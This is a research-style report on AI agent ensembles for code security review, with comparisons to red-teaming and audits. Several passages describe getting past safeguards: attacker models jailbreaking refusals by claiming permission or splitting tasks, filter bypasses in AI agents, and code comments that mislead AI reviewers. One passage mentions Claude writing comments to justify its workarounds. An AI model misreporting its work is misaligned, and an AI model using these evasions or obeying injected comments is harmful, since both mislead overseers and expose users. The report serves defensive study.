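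Microsoft reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private sample driver, with no false positives in that run. It also reports that, in past versions of two Windows components, MDASH found 96% of the 28 vulnerabilities Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one component and all seven in the other.

These results are much better than Forescout's 40%, but the tests were easier in some ways. The driver is sample code that Microsoft uses in job interviews, and its many flaws make high precision easier. Microsoft also built its specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes, and it doesn't say whether it excluded the 35 test cases from that material. Seven flaws is also a small sample, since a system with a 65% chance of finding each one would find all seven about one time in twenty. Microsoft warns that the historical results do not predict how many future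 flaws MDASH will find.

The 16 new vulnerabilities that MDASH had helped to find by May 2026 are better evidence in one respect, because nobody knew the answers in advance. Four were critical. One involved a mistake spread across six source files, in which two parts of a program were each written to free the same piece of memory. Another part of the code handled the same situation correctly, and the contrast helped to reveal the error. Microsoft says that systems using a single model tend to miss such flaws, but it does not report testing one on the same code with the same budget.

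Microsoft has not said how many candidates the debate or the proof stage rejects, or how many of the rejected ones were real flaws, so it is unclear how much the debate improves on a single validator.

MDASH always runs a general reviewer alongside the specialists, and Kim says it catches more than half of all the bugs found. Those tend to be the shallower ones, while the specialists find particular flaws that it would miss. He argues that putting all the specialists' instructions into one prompt would distract the model, and Clinton at Anthropic makes a similar argument. The figure supports keeping a generalist in any ensemble. It doesn't show that the specialists' instructions account for the rest of the bugs, because 100 further runs of the general reviewer would have found some of them.

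## Evidence on probing safeguards

A missing ownership check is hard to notice as well as hard to prove. Unlike the injection flaw in the invoice function, it isn't on a line that a reviewer can point to. An ownership check is a safeguard, a part of a system meant to block harmful or unauthorised actions. Input filters and sandboxes are also safeguards.

Suppose the developer fixes the function by comparing the account's owner with the logged-in customer. A reviewer could confirm that the new line works by reading it, but customers may also be able to download an invoice as a PDF, export a year's invoices or restore a deleted one, and each route may have its own code in a different file. To review the safeguard, the reviewer has to state the rule (customers may see and change only their own invoices), list every route to the invoices, and look for one that lets the owner of account 7 reach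 account 8's invoices.

If the export route lacks the check, nothing in its code looks wrong. It works for every customer who exports their own invoices, so ordinary tests pass. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found a similar gap in a plugin for the messaging platform Mattermost. The routes for editing and deleting a comment checked that the user owned it, but the route for undeleting one did not.

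Stating the rule can be difficult because, as *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes, web applications seldom come with an explicit access policy. Older detection tools therefore infer the rules from the code, and one, MACE, looks for inconsistent checks. That approach could expose the undelete route, but it could not detect a check that is missing from every route in an application.

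### Listing every route

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguard probing on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications, without separating generated code from human-written code. In this system, agents first list the application's routes. Another agent then examines each route, writes down what it should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each guarantee, and tries to describe a request that would violate that guarantee.

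The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions using the same model, MiniMax-2.5:

| Method | Known flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per case | Reports confirmed by an AI validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent auditing the whole codebase | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, stating rules and trying to break them | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

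Nearly all the gain came from auditing the routes one by one. The agent auditing the whole codebase used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and in 24 of the 30 cases it stopped because it treated the audit as complete. However, the comparison did not equalise spending. The full system cost a median of $44 per run, and several whole-codebase audits for the same money might have found more than three flaws.

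Stating the rules cut the number of reports by a third without losing known flaws. It is less certain that this improved precision. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the AI validator's answers confirmed 42% of the full system's findings and 43% of those from the version without stated rules.

Of the 11 flaws the full system missed, three were on routes it never listed. The other eight were on routes that agents read without reporting the flaw. Repeating the review helped only a little. On the eight smallest cases, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%.

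### Checks that restrict nothing

A reviewer can also find a check and wrongly assume that it works. Yang, Kang and colleagues describe a business-intelligence platform where users can delete their own access tokens, which let other programs log in for them. Before deleting a token, the code checks only whether the user may delete their own tokens, which is always allowed. It never looks up who owns the token in the request, so anyone who learns another user's token identifier can delete that token. When the researchers showed a model this code and asked for authorisation flaws, it reported none.

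Their system, FLINT, limits its reliance on a model's judgement. The model lists the places where each route reads or changes stored data, along with the checks that seem to protect them. Conventional software then traces where the values in each check come from and determines whether the check runs before the data access. The model can raise an alarm on its own but cannot dismiss one. This would protect a finding from the kind of false consensus that Qiu and Gill saw.

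FLINT found 112 previously unreported flaws in 44 of 57 open-source applications, and the researchers reproduced each one on a local copy using two low-privilege accounts. In only 40 of them, the code had no check at all, and in another 41 it checked the wrong object. The study covers only access control and does not separate generated code from human-written code.

The researchers also tested FLINT and other reviewers on 69 routes before and after developers fixed a known flaw. All the reviewers in this table used the same DeepSeek model, and the percentages are averages across codebases.

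| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model given FLINT's code extract | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code, free to read the whole codebase | 91.9% | 12.3% |

Claude Code did better than FLINT on both measures but cost four to five times as much. However, the researchers told Claude Code which route to examine, while the whole-codebase agent in the ABSENTIA test had to choose for itself. That may explain much of the difference between Claude Code's results and that agent's, and it is another reason to list the routes first.

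FLINT's strictness also produces many reports. On five whole applications, it reported a flaw in 49% of the 786 functions that handled requests. The researchers read the 24 reports that FLINT ranked highest and judged eight real or plausible, seven minor and nine wrong.

### NOVA's 14,090 findings

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes a much larger search by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's system, NOVA, searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities.

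NOVA divides work among its agents by stage rather than by kind of flaw. A scoping agent chooses a codebase and a search strategy. Discovery agents, running on several models, read the code in parallel and rank possible flaws. Other agents build a proof of concept for each of the strongest candidates and replay it in a clean environment. Gatekeeper agents then decide whether to publish the findings, archive them or search again, and no person is involved until the final review.

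NOVA also breaks the search into specific questions and records which paths it has checked. But the questions in Zou's examples are about whether a user's input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. They are better suited to finding injection flaws than missing permission checks, where the operation may be safe for an authorized user.

Zou says that access-control flaws dominated the findings in PHP, Java and Python projects, but gives no total for them. NOVA searched for all kinds of security flaws, and the account does not list those in generated code separately.

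The error rate is also unknown, because Zou reports neither false positives nor how many candidates NOVA rejected. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) points out that Unit 42 named no affected project and published no CVE identifiers, so outsiders can't check the findings. Only 85 of them matched public records, most of which appeared after NOVA had found the flaw. That is good evidence for those 85 findings but provides little evidence about the other 14,005.

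The total may also count some flaws many times. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses and reported 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of them. It had a working proof of concept from the application itself in 2,776 of those cases, or about two-thirds.

Whether an access-control finding is valid also depends on what the application's owners meant to allow, and Zou does not explain how NOVA's validators determine this. Unit 42's earlier tool, which looked only for access-control flaws, is easier to assess because the team named affected projects, including Grafana and Harbor, and listed 17 CVE identifiers.

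### Filters, tool limits and automated attackers

AI systems have their own safeguards, such as input filters that block harmful requests before they reach the model and tool limits that stop an AI agent from running certain commands. Reviewers can examine the code of these safeguards as they would a permission check. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found command filters that attackers could bypass in 10 of 11 agents. The filters inspected a command's text, but the shell, which runs the command, could interpret that text differently, so a filter could approve a destructive command that looked harmless.

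A model's training to refuse harmful requests is also a safeguard, but it has no code to review, so teams test it by attacking it. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes requests, the target responds, and a judge usually decides whether the attack worked. A team can give each attacker a different strategy, such as claiming to have permission or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, for the same reason it would give code reviewers different perspectives.

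*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker chooses its own strategy. Tava trained a Qwen model to attack a small Phi-4 model, rewarding it whenever a judge model rated an attack successful, and then tested it on 26 harmful requests from a public collection. Across three training runs, the success rate of the attacker's first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The variety of its attacks, measured by how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning, fell to 61–63% of its original level.

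An attacker can achieve a high success rate with a narrow search. If one trick worked on all 26 requests, the attacker would score 100% but might have revealed only one weakness. To repair the safeguard, a team needs to know how many different weaknesses it has, just as a developer needs a list of distinct flaws.

A single attacker can still be very effective. In *Agent vs. Agent*, Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker on 115 harmful tasks for AI agents with tools. Having the attacker reflect on its attempts and refine its requests raised its success rate against OpenAI's o4-mini by up to 162% in relative terms. The attacker reached 86% success against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

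A single attacker can keep varying its attacks as it makes more attempts. In *SIRAJ* (2025), a trained attacker's success rate against GPT-5 kept rising with more rounds, and an average of 94% of its test runs across different agents followed distinct paths, though those paths could still exploit the same weakness. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a vulnerable computer system, rather than against a model's refusals, and counted between 28 and 98 distinct strategies per model. Differences in settings and interrupted runs make the models hard to compare, but repetition alone clearly produced some variety.

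None of these experiments compares attackers assigned different strategies with a single attacker given the same number of attempts, so it is still unclear whether varied attackers do better. A fair test would give both sides the same model and budget, and count the distinct weaknesses they found as well as their successful attacks.

### A judge's verdict and a reproduced flaw

A judge model's verdict is weaker evidence than a reproduced code flaw. Anyone can repeat the two-account test of the ownership flaw, and the attack should fail after the fix. A judge model has to classify responses as harmful enough to count or not, and it may count a useless answer that sounds dangerous or miss a harmful one in unusual wording.

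Training can make a judge's mistakes a bigger problem. In Tava's experiment, the judge's verdict was also the attacker's reward, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. Judges can also distort comparisons between methods. In the ABSENTIA test, a precision gain measured with the AI validator did not appear in the human check. For agents with tools, a program can sometimes replace the judge by checking whether the agent actually deleted a file or sent a message.

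### Misleading the reviewer

An AI reviewer is a safeguard too, and an attacker can try to influence it through the code it reads. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that a model receives its instructions and any outside text as a single stream, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands. A code comment can therefore affect the review even though it doesn't change how the program runs.

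Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) measured this in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, using code that AI models had generated for 164 short programming tasks. They inserted a function designed to steal a password file and checked whether it survived review. They did not score ordinary security flaws. The table shows how often the function survived, averaged over three runs. In the first two rows, the attacker reinserted the function each time the model revised the code.

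| Reviewers and attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester only | 100% | 100% |
| Tester and general reviewer | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Tester and security agent | 0% | 0% |
| Security agent, with comments falsely saying the code was inactive | 2.4% to 43.1% | 0% to 4.7% |
| Security agent, with comments containing mislabelled examples | 72.0% | 86.6% |

Without misleading comments, the security agent stopped every attack with only one extra model call per task. With GPT-4.1-mini, it also passed 99.2% of clean programs. This is encouraging evidence for a security perspective, since the general reviewer's instructions covered only correctness. But the security agent checked only the final code, while the general reviewer could see several drafts, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

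The misleading comments worked much better than disguising the malicious code, which never fooled GPT-4.1-mini. Adding a second model would help against some of these comments. If a program were rejected whenever either model objected, false claims that code was inactive would succeed at most 4.7% of the time, because Mistral caught the rest. The mislabelled examples would still succeed at least 58.6% of the time, even if the two models' misses overlapped as little as possible.

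These models are small and now old, and such comments may affect stronger models less. The tasks were also unusually easy to review, because each program was short and the malicious function was unrelated to the program's purpose. A large codebase would have more places to hide such a function.

Comments could mislead a reviewer even when no attacker wrote them, like the ones Claude wrote to justify its workarounds in Bun. A team could give one reviewer the code without comments, but this might also remove useful information, such as the trade rules in Zietsman's early experiment.

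FLINT offers some protection because its software checks the model's claims. Yang, Kang and colleagues told a model to get unsafe data accesses approved using any argument it could base on the real code. An early attempt got approval for three of 34 known flaws, and the researchers added rules to close the gaps it had used. After more rounds of attacks and fixes, the model could no longer get approval for any access they knew to be unguarded, though one of the last attempts had found a gap in a version they considered final. Misleading text could also make the model leave an access off its list, and FLINT would then never check that access.

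## How the method compares with red-teaming and third-party audits

A developer's own ensemble of AI reviewers can do part of what a red team or an outside audit does. A reviewer that looks for a way past a permission check does some of an attacker's work, and a list of confirmed flaws can look much like an audit firm's report. But official definitions of both red-teaming and third-party audits include things that the ensemble lacks.

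### What red teams and auditors do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group of people whom an organisation authorises to imitate an adversary's attacks. The team aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work in practice. NIST also defines a *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, in which the defenders, called the blue team, face these mock attackers over a significant period and under set rules.

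On the billing website, a red team's goal might be to get a stranger's invoices without the staff noticing. The team could use the missing ownership check in the invoice function or trick an employee into revealing a password. Once one method works, the team has less reason to list the website's other flaws. However, the company learns whether its staff spotted the attack and how they responded, which nobody can learn by reading code. Automated attacks on an AI model's refusals are also called red-teaming, but they usually test only that safeguard.

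NIST defines an *audit* as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets set criteria. An organisation can audit itself, which is a first-party audit, or an outside party can do it. Under this definition, an audit that a contractor does on the organisation's behalf is still internal. NIST's definition of a *security audit* also includes detecting breaches and recommending changes.

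An auditor of the billing website might start from the criterion that customers can see only their own records. The auditor would look for evidence that the company has this rule, tests it and fixes failures, and might also ask who knows the database password. Software companies often use "audit" more narrowly to mean a search of the code by hired experts, who may work from their own knowledge instead of a fixed list of criteria. Legally required audits of AI developers examine the company's safety practices, not each piece of code.

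The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual projects vary.

| | Ensemble run by the developer | Red-teaming | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What flaws does this code contain? | Can an attacker reach a chosen goal, and will the defenders stop it? | Does the system or organisation meet the stated criteria? |
| Who sets the scope | The developer | The organisation and the red team, through agreed goals and rules | The auditor and the client, often following a published standard |
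| Access | Source code, and sometimes a test copy of the software | A live or realistic system, often without source code | The records, systems, staff and code that the scope covers |
| Independence from the developer | None | Varies, since a red team can consist of employees | Required |
| Standard of proof | Anything from a model's opinion to a working proof of concept | An attack that succeeds | Documented evidence for each conclusion |
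| Output | A list of findings | An account of the attacks and the defenders' response | A signed report on the stated scope |
| Who answers for the result | The developer who accepts the code | The red team for its account, the organisation for any fixes | The audit body for its conclusions, the organisation for any fixes |

myctrl.tools' *CA-02(01) Control Assessments* reproduces a NIST rule that independent assessors must have no real or apparent conflict of interest regarding the development or running of the system, and must not assess their own work.

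A developer's ensemble fails this test even if its reviewers run on another company's model, because the developer still writes the instructions, selects the files and decides which findings to ignore. On the billing website, the developer could tell an access-control reviewer to act as a hostile customer but leave out the file that exports a year's invoices. The reviewer then could not find a missing check in that file. This can happen by accident, because people can easily leave out a file they wrongly believe is safe.

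### Three findings, fifteen findings and a report with twenty-three

In *Build a Multi-Agent AI Code Review Pipeline*, Aboutika, a security researcher writing for the bug-bounty platform HackenProof, compares AI reviewers with the judges' final report on the same code. The code was a blockchain lending program of about 5,000 lines, and Aboutika doesn't say whether people or AI models wrote it. The report listed 23 findings, but Aboutika doesn't separate security flaws from other bugs.

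A single prompt to audit the code produced three findings, about one of which was in the final report. Aboutika then ran several reviewers on the same code with the same model, assigning each reviewer a single class of bug. Together they produced 15 findings.

The general reviewer's most serious mistake was to dismiss a flaw it had already noticed. The program let someone take out a loan in another account's name. It recorded the debt against that account but checked whether the person making the request could afford it. The general reviewer suspected a problem, then wrongly decided that a later check would catch it. A reviewer assigned to examine only this behaviour reported the flaw.

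Another reviewer only had to check that each function received its inputs in the right order. It found a fee calculation with two inputs swapped, which made the program charge the wrong amount without any visible error. The general reviewer had seen the same line and marked it as probably fine. Aboutika doesn't say whether these two narrow instructions were written before or after the bugs were known. If they were written after, the reviewers had an easier task than they would have on unfamiliar code.

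The ensemble reported 15 findings, but Aboutika never scored all of them against the 23 flaws in the report, so some could be false positives or flaws that the report didn't list. The article says only that the findings included the serious flaw the general reviewer had dismissed and "a couple more". If that means three in total, recall could be anywhere from 13% (3 of 23) to 65% (15 of 23).

Some of the 15 could also be duplicates. Aboutika's software merges two findings only if they have exactly the same location, so if two reviewers describe the same flaw's location differently, it is listed twice. Aboutika accepts this because a more aggressive merge might hide a real flaw.

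Nine of the 15 findings came from more than one reviewer, which is a lot of agreement for reviewers with different assignments. Aboutika treats agreement as a sign that a finding is real. But the assignments may have overlapped, since the published version of the system has one reviewer for access control and another for permission checks that span several functions. Both report the same flaw in the sample program included with that version. The reviewers in the lending test also used the same model, so they could have made the same mistakes.

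The test also didn't compare the result with repeated runs of the general prompt. Aboutika calls the result a hint and says the system doesn't replace auditors. The system is meant to replace the first quick read of the code, which leaves a person more time to look for attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps and for rules that are broken only by several functions together.

Aboutika says an agent that sees only one function will never find such flaws. But this system sends every reviewer the whole program, so missing code can't be the main obstacle. The narrow instructions may be part of the problem, because a reviewer told to look for only one class of bug has no reason to follow a sequence of transactions outside that class.

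### Experts between the models and the maintainers

In Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI launched in June with the security company Trail of Bits, outside engineers check AI models' findings before the code's owners see them (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). The programme covers widely used open-source projects such as cURL, Python and Go. Neither company separates generated code from human-written code, and their totals mix security flaws with other problems.

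The engineers begin each project by asking the software's maintainers where help would be most useful, then search the code with OpenAI's models. They vary both the search method and the kind of flaw they look for. One system takes an old published vulnerability and looks for the same pattern elsewhere, then puts each candidate through two checks for false positives and one for duplicates. Another method gives identical inputs to two programs that follow the same standard. If they behave differently, one of them may have a bug.

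OpenAI says Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it, because the models also produce "a high volume of false positives". The engineers reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, corrected the severity and checked each finding against the project's documents and threat model. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that models without guidance rate everything as critical. Written security guidance from the maintainers of a Python cryptography library was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives.

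The companies don't say how many candidates the engineers rejected, so readers can't calculate the models' precision or the benefit of the human check. They do give some figures on what happened to the findings that passed. In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, and maintainers had already merged 37 patches. Some of these added tests or ordinary features, so the numbers are not a count of vulnerabilities.

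Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives later totals for 72 codebases. The programme had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679 of them, of which maintainers had accepted 472. About two-thirds of the issues still had no patch. This backlog and Forescout's long validation work both support Trail of Bits' view that finding bugs is now the easy part. An accepted patch is better evidence than a model's verdict, although a maintainer may accept a harmless improvement that fixes no real flaw.

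The same page quotes maintainers who had already paid for audits or received many AI-generated reports. One says the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, after an audit the year before and "countless" AI audits by other people. Another describes old bugs that several audits and an extensive AI search had missed. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they aren't a fair sample, but they do illustrate that an audit can also miss flaws. They also don't show how much of the success came from newer models and how much from the engineers using them.

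Patch the Planet resembles a third-party audit because an outside company confirms the evidence and puts its name to the findings. The published accounts describe patches, tests and bug reports, but no judgement on whether a whole project meets set criteria. A project that accepts five fixes still has no statement from Trail of Bits about the rest of its code. Under NIST's independence rule, Trail of Bits should also not audit its own patches later. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models find real flaws.

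### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Cloudflare says in the documentation for its OAuth library that the AI model Claude wrote much of the code and that security experts checked every line against the relevant standards. OAuth lets someone give an application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Willison (2025) quotes the library's author as saying that it took a few days to build and would have taken weeks or months by hand.

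In May 2025, two notices described security flaws in the library. The first involves the end of an OAuth login, when the service sends the user's browser back to the application with a code that the application exchanges for access. The service must check that the return address is one the application has registered. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute their own address and receive the code.

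According to GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the library checked the redirect address when an application exchanged its authorization code, but not before sending the code out, when the check matters more. The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker had to get someone who had already approved an application to visit a malicious website. The attack also worked only if the service approved returning applications automatically, as many do.

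The second flaw let an attacker skip PKCE, a safeguard that makes a stolen authorization code harder to use. GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) rates its severity as medium (5.3) and says the flaw bypasses the protection completely. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5.

According to the first notice, the library's author knew about the address check and thought about it a lot during the design, but forgot to make sure it was in the code. As with the invoice function's missing ownership check, no individual line looked wrong. A person or model that went through the OAuth standard one requirement at a time might well have noticed the omission.

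Outside specialists found other weaknesses. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* alleges that "fundamental design flaws" remained after the expert review, but Ory sells competing software. It also argues that generated code is tiring to review, because experts must build a detailed understanding of code that the next prompt may change. The library's generator for random token identifiers also favoured some characters, which made the identifiers slightly more predictable, though probably not enough for an attacker to guess one.

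The project's public history casts some doubt on the claim that experts reviewed every line. On the first day, one developer made 21 changes directly to the main version with no visible review. The experts may have reviewed the code later, but an outsider can't confirm that from the history. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* listed no new published vulnerabilities for the library in the first half of 2026, which could mean that the code is now sound or that few people have looked closely.

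Cloudflare says the human reviewers made many improvements to Claude's first version, but not how many security flaws they caught, so we don't have a recall figure for them. The case does show that a flaw covered at length in the standard can remain in AI-written code after expert human review.

### The dispute over replacing human review

*The End of Code Review* proposes to stop requiring human review for most changes. It reports no new experiment and relies on earlier studies, which suggest that human reviewers mostly comment on style and minor improvements and often miss deep errors, even though developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. The paper also argues that AI models can serve the other purposes of review, such as enforcing a team's conventions and explaining changes to colleagues.

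According to the paper, AI coding tools make the problem worse because they increase the amount of code without giving people more time to read it. As the queue grows, human reviewers start to approve anything that looks plausible and passes its tests. The proposed method would replace human approval with a sign-off from AI reviewers, backed by test results, security scans and a record of the AI reviewers' reasoning. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

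The point about queues is persuasive, since an engineer who approves fifty generated changes a day can't have read them all closely. The evidence that AI reviewers can take over is weaker. Much of it concerns models fixing problems that people have already described, which is a different task from finding unreported flaws. The paper also calls AI reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average, and repeated runs of one model can return different findings.

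The paper acknowledges several risks of its own proposal:

- An AI reviewer may approve a change without signalling any doubt.
- If one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the author and reviewer may share blind spots.
- An attacker may hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, and no defence fully prevents this.
- If an automatically approved change causes harm, there may be no person who is accountable for it.

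For the first two, the paper relies on agreement among several reviewers and on specialised security models for the final check. Consensus helps only if at least one reviewer can see the flaw. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss a flaw only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, together they miss about 10% of flaws, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 10%.

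Using different models should shrink the shared part, though Echo's comparison could not measure by how much. Adding a person doesn't guarantee a fresh view either, as the OAuth library shows. The case for keeping people therefore depends partly on whether, given enough time, they find flaws the models miss.

Even if AI reviewers found more flaws than people do, someone would still have to answer for each approval. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* argues that every finding is a claim that "needs a name on it", and that the model that raised it can't sign it off. The author's company uses two AI security reviewers, one for ordinary changes and one for changes to code that uses AI models. The first mostly returns false positives, which the author clears by hand, and neither has replaced human review.

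The argument goes too far in claiming that a system able to clear its own false positives would not produce so many. That may be true of one model checking itself, but it doesn't rule out a separate validator that runs the code. The point about names is stronger, and it matters even more for approvals than for findings. A false finding takes up some of an engineer's time, while a mistaken approval can expose customers to a flaw that nobody is investigating because nobody has reported it.

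However, a signature does little good if the person signing hasn't read the code. For routine changes, it might be better to make a named person responsible for the review system. That person would decide which changes need human approval, examine a sample of the automatic approvals and answer for flaws that get through. Anthropic already has people check a sample of Claude's approvals. *The End of Code Review* suggests something similar, governing AI reviewers like other automated checks, but it doesn't say who would be responsible.

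### What an auditor could accept

An ensemble could save an outside auditor a lot of work if the developer kept good records. The most useful records would let the auditor reproduce the findings. For the missing ownership check, the developer could supply the exact version of the website and a script for the two-account test. The auditor could then confirm the flaw by running the script, without trusting the model that found it.

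In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of possible issues and produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. An auditor could rerun those 32 demonstrations but would have to treat the other issues as unconfirmed.

The auditor would also need a record of what the ensemble examined, since an empty report doesn't prove that the reviewers read the relevant files. The record should include the code version, the models, each reviewer's instructions, and the findings that validators rejected, with the reasons for rejection. It should also list anything the developer excluded, such as the files that Cloudflare's software removes before a review begins. The developer should save the reviewers' original reports, because a later run may return different findings and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

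Auditors already use other kinds of automated tools. The US Government Accountability Office clarified what documentation it requires for these tools in its latest manual for auditing federal information systems (GAO, 2026). A similar rule could presumably cover AI reviewers, but even with good documentation, an auditor would not know how many flaws the reviewers had missed.

Records can't make the developer's ensemble independent. An auditor could instead run a separate ensemble and choose its files, perspectives and validators. The auditor would then be responsible for the result, as with any other tool, and would still have to watch for shared blind spots, particularly if the reviewers ran on the same model that wrote the code.

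A clean report alone would not show that the billing website keeps customers' records separate. The auditor would want the two-account test run on every route to the invoices. The auditor would also have to look beyond the code, at whether the live site has the company's latest fixes and what staff do when a customer reports seeing someone else's invoice.
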